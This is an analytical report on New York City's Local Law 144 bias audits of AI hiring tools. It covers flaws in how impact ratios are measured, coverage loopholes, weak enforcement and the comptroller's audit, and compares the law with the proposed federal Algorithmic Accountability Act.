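DCWP does not allow auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, for example from their name. This avoids one source of error, but it means that an audit's completeness depends on how many applicants choose to disclose this information. *Auditing the Audits* suggests that auditors report the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, which would narrow the range of possible ratios without requiring applicants to disclose more.

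### The median and the top of the list

The scoring rate has a different problem. Employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, both have a scoring rate of 50%, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if 20 people in the first group score above 80 and nobody in the second group does, an employer who interviews the top 20 will take all of them from the first group, and the second group's selection rate will be zero.

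A less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The impact ratio is 0.82 at the median, above four-fifths, but about 0.64 among the top tenth of applicants. A small difference in averages matters more when an employer is more selective, and the audit measures its effect at the median, where few employers set their cutoff.

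In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues tested the measure on real data before enforcement began. They work at Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, along with its actual cut-off of 50 out of 100. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with the ratios at that cut-off, once for race and once for sex. In four of the 20 comparisons, the two measures disagreed about whether some group's ratio was below 0.8. In three of those, the ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth, the median gave a false alarm for Asian candidates, whose ratio was just under 0.80 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off.

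The median gave the same result as the company's actual cut-off in 16 of 20 comparisons, but that cut-off was in the middle of the scale. The median should be least accurate when the cut-off is near the top. It was still an improvement on the city's first draft, which compared average scores. For Black candidates in the same model, the averages gave a comfortable ratio of 0.84, while the median gave 0.72 and the actual cut-off gave 0.70.

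Using the median is defensible because a vendor often doesn't know what cut-off each customer will choose, and a single cut-off makes tools easier to compare. Filippi and colleagues propose measures that avoid choosing a single cut-off by using every possible one, such as the average impact ratio across all cut-offs. An auditor who has the scores can calculate this average without more data.

### Pooled data, test data and small groups

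An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use on candidates. This data can come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule does not set a minimum share for the employer's own data or require the employers in the pool to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.94. The final rule allows this even if that employer has three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit.

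Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but a reader comparing the four companies would partly be looking at the same results. In 62% of the audits, the team could not identify the job the employer used the tool for.

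A gap in one kind of job can disappear when an auditor combines it with others. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women reached the shortlist at only 0.79 times the men's rate for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 times for full-time jobs. Low-paid and part-time jobs showed no gap in men's favor.

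Galdón-Clavell, who runs the audit firm Eticas, slightly overstates the case when she argues that a New York audit would have found the system non-discriminatory. Such an audit would also have tested race and intersectional groups, and it could have used shortlisting as the outcome instead of hiring. The Barcelona data can't separate the platform's effect from staff decisions or account for candidates' qualifications. But the New York rule would not have required an auditor to split the results by salary or working hours. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a similar finding from a Stanford study, that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

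If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP doesn't define statistical significance or specify what test data should look like, although the summary must include an explanation of where the data came from. An employer can end up using test data because it never asks applicants for their race or sex. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% used test data, 75% used historical data and the rest were unclear. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. If the groups are large enough, random scores will usually produce similar rates for every group whatever the real tool does, so such an audit provides almost no evidence about the tool.

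An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for the exclusion. In the city's résumé-screening example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. They make up 17 of about 2,570 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could have left that ratio out. There is a statistical case for doing so, because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

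Under the threshold, some groups may almost never get a ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) compares the threshold with census figures for New York City. Native American women are about 0.1% of the population, and women of two or more races are 1.8%. An audit whose applicants mirrored the city could leave out both groups. Reporting every ratio with a margin of error would address the statistical problem without excluding any group.

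### The case for publishing the figures anyway

The best defense of the law is that it makes comparable figures public where none existed. The federal workforce reports count the people a company employs, not the people its software turned away. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino criticize nearly every part of the calculation but welcome the law as an important step toward standard independent audits. *Auditing the Audits* depended on the law, because it found the low ratios, the repeated results and the random scores in documents that employers and vendors published to comply with it.

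This defense is strongest when the tool selects candidates outright and the employer uses its own recent data and knows the race and sex of most applicants. The impact ratio then describes how the employer's actual applicants fared. The defense is much weaker for a scoring tool audited with pooled data, because the ratio may not reflect the employer's applicants or its cut-off.

The figures are also less comparable than the common formula suggests. The formula divides by the highest rate, so an impact ratio should never be above 1. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. For two tools that detect plagiarism or analyze images, being "selected" was bad for the candidate, so a high selection rate was unfavorable to a group.

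Some companies have claimed more for their audits than the results support. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another company's dashboard showed every result in green but used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Goodman and Tréhu predicted this kind of false assurance. The law doesn't require companies to make such claims, but it sets no pass mark, so they can make up their own.

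Comparing a tool with its own past results should be easier than comparing it with another company's, and it can be useful. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 in five years. But the New York law only requires employers to post their most recent audit, and some replace the old one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a successor from 2024, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

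## Coverage and enforcement in New York, and the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act

An employer in New York City needs a bias audit only if its software counts as a hiring tool under Local Law 144. In practice, employers decide this themselves, and most have published no audit.

### What counts as a hiring tool

The City Council wrote a broad definition. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The final rule issued by the City of New York reads that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the tool's output does at least one of the following:

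- It is the only factor the employer considers.
- It is one of several criteria and counts for more than any other.
- It overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer combines a résumé score with a recruiter's rating and a writing test. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if the recruiter's rating counts for 34% and the other two for 33% each. It also doesn't need one if the score and the recruiter's rating have equal weight, because the score doesn't outweigh the rating.

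Few recruiters use written weights, which makes the test even harder to apply. A recruiter who sees a score of 35 beside a résumé may barely read the résumé, yet the employer can describe the score as one consideration among many.

Having a human in the process does not automatically exempt an employer. The law covers screening at any stage, so it applies to a tool that rejects half the applicants before anyone sees them, even if a manager chooses whom to hire from the rest. Saying that it doesn't rely solely on the tool does not exempt an employer either. But an employer can plausibly claim that the law doesn't apply if someone looks at every application and the employer says that this person's view counts at least as much as the score.

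The law also doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. It doesn't cover a scoring formula either, if humans chose all the inputs and weights by hand.

The city's first draft of the rule, in September 2022, would have covered output used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the city dropped "or modify" in December. Those two words might have covered a recruiter who moves a candidate from "yes" to "maybe" after seeing a low score. The city widened the technical part of the definition by removing a requirement that the model be refined with training and testing data or a similar method.

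### Lobbying, auditors and data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts during the law's first months. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The researchers also read the 46 public comments from the last round of rulemaking. Vendors had asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups often wanted the city to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept the test.

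The comments show what the industry wanted, but they can't explain why the city agreed to the three-part test, which was already in the first published draft. Earlier lobbying might explain it. The city also rejected some industry requests, including one hiring platform's proposal that companies use an internal team instead of an independent auditor.

Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that some employers did early audits in-house, reasoning that another department of the same company was independent. The final rule forbids this.

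The rule is less clear about outside firms that also sell advice. Some interviewees helped clients prepare for an audit or fix problems it had found, and one said working closely with clients produced better audits. Others thought an auditor should only assess. Two pointed out that federal law bars a public company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services, but Local Law 144 has no such rule.

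Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to release it, citing confidentiality. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. An auditor said the guidance on selecting data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

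Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors could gain business if the law covered more employers, so their complaints about its scope deserve some caution. Their account of how easily an audit can be manipulated is more persuasive, because it reflects badly on their own trade. Some auditors also reported benefits, such as clients documenting their systems for the first time.

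### 391 employers and null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. These were the totals after the researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
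|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse jobs. Because the students didn't submit applications, they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

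The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no hiring tool, may have decided that the law does not cover the tool they use, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they do not know which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

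Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected, or about 2%, were below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the later finding by Gerchick and colleagues that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. If about 2% of ratios are low and they are distributed at random, roughly 40% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one low ratio.

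The published audits may still show better results than the unpublished ones. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a plaintiff could use them in a discrimination suit that might cost far more than the city's fines.

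At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. This reduces the number of biased tools in use, but it helps applicants only if the human screeners who replace the tools are fairer, and the law does not require audits of those screeners.

### Fines, complaints and the comptroller's audit

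The fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 each, and every day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so a large employer's total could be higher. The city can also ask a court to order compliance.

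The city must find a violation before it can impose a fine, and its enforcement agency, DCWP, has mostly waited for complaints. Applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have no reason to complain. DCWP testified to the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first".

The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical audit in December 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number was partly due to the complaint system. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls were not routed to DCWP. One caller was told to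 complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some concerning auditors' independence and the data they used. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several.

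All 32 companies came from collections of published audits assembled by university and civil liberties researchers. The city was therefore checking only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them, and it could not have found one that wrongly claimed to be exempt.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources. But two complaints and a review of employers that had come forward could not have produced such evidence. The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and closer review of audits. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had flagged.

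Wright and colleagues attribute some of this to the law, which they say gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But the comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely does it. If the comptroller is right, null compliance is partly the city's choice. A researcher can't make an employer explain how much weight its recruiters give a score, but a regulator can at least ask for records and a demonstration of the tool.

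### DCWP under Samuel Levine

The agency has become more aggressive since January 2026, when Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. It has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October, shortly after a speech that stressed enforcing existing laws.

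Hiring tools have not been prominent in this work so far. Levine's first initiatives concerned consumer fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to be public.

The council has not fixed the coverage test either. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a single study of how AI tools affect the city's own employees, and it expires once the city submits the report. Hoodline reports that a separate council bill would create an office to take complaints about AI and refer cases to other agencies. The office might help applicants who know that a tool assessed them.

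### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act would instead make companies assess their own systems and report to the FTC. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the current version in 2025, as S. 2164 and H.R. 5511. Their 2019 version let companies decide whether to publish their assessments. The 2022 version added reports to the FTC and a public repository, and the 2023 version kept both.

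The bill covers automated systems used for "critical decisions", meaning those with a significant effect on a person's access to such things as jobs, credit, housing, education or health care. A company that uses such a system is covered if it meets any of these tests:

- It has more than $50 million in average annual receipts.
- It has more than $250 million in equity value.
- It uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to develop or run such systems.

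Vendors that expect larger covered companies to use their systems for critical decisions face lower thresholds of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. The bill would cover only companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks and most nonprofits. Many lenders that must send adverse action notices would therefore be exempt, although nonbank lenders could be covered.

The bill would require a covered company to carry out an impact assessment before deploying a system and continue it during use. The company would have to test the system's accuracy and privacy risks, and check whether it performs differently by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, including combinations of them. It would also have to evaluate any older process the system replaces, consider whether people can contest a decision, and consult employees and outside groups where possible.

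The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before deployment and another each year. The FTC would publish a limited part of that information in a searchable repository. The agency would have two years to write the detailed regulations, which would take effect two years later.

The bill requires companies to try to eliminate or reduce any likely harm that would have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's life. If a company leaves such a harm in place, it must document why, including what compelling and nondiscriminatory interest justifies the harm and why it could not serve that interest another way. The bill sets no outcome standard and does not make a disparity illegal.

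This goes further than disclosure, because a company that found a serious harm and ignored it would be in breach. But the company would only have to try to address the harm. It could make a reasonable attempt, fail, document the result and keep using the system, as long as no other law forbade it.

### What the bill would repair in New York

| Problem under Local Law 144 | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
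|---|---|
| Employers can escape by giving a tool less weight | Covers systems whose output is one basis for a decision |
| Vendors hold the data but owe no audit | Larger vendors must assess their own systems |
| No central register | Public FTC repository |
| Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | FTC penalties of more than $50,000 per violation |
| No duty to respond to a bad result | Duty to try to reduce serious harms |
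| No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Disputes over who is independent | No independent audit required |

The change in coverage would matter most. Under the federal test, an employer could not avoid coverage by making a résumé score count for 33% instead of 40%, because the score would still be a basis for its decision. Wright and colleagues similarly recommend defining coverage by a system's purpose rather than by how much an employer says it relies on the result.

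The Act would reduce null compliance but not eliminate it. A company missing from the repository might be breaking the law, or it might be too small to be covered, outside the FTC's jurisdiction or not using such a system. An investigator would still have to find out which, though a company's revenue would be easier to check than the weight its recruiters give to a score.

The bill is weaker on independence than New York's law. It mentions independent auditing only as one way for a company to consult outsiders, so a company could do the whole assessment itself. Manheim and colleagues' warning that internal audits easily turn into safety-washing therefore applies to the bill. The public could also learn less about any one tool, since the bill does not require the repository to include impact ratios. New York's audits would still continue, because the bill expressly does not preempt state or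 local law.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the FTC, which would write the regulations, receive the reports and bring cases. The bill would give it dozens of new staff, but the agency gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026 and might take a narrow view of which harms count. State attorneys general could also sue. Massachusetts handled the Earnest case itself, but under the bill states would be enforcing the FTC's regulations. Individuals would have no right to sue under it.

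Supporters of the bill argue that companies should look for discrimination before a system harms people, and that regulators and the public don't currently know where companies use these systems. The New York research supports the second point. Groves and colleagues recommend a central repository, duties for vendors, and impact assessments alongside audits, and the bill contains versions of all three.

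The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes AI-specific regulation, objected to the 2019 version because it held algorithms to a higher standard than people making the same decisions. The current bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to evaluate the process that a new system replaces. But an employer that relies entirely on biased recruiters would still not have to conduct an assessment. The objection therefore still has some merit, though it is a better argument for assessing human decisions too than for exempting automated ones.

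Congress has not enacted any version of the bill. S. 2164 and H.R. 5511 will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
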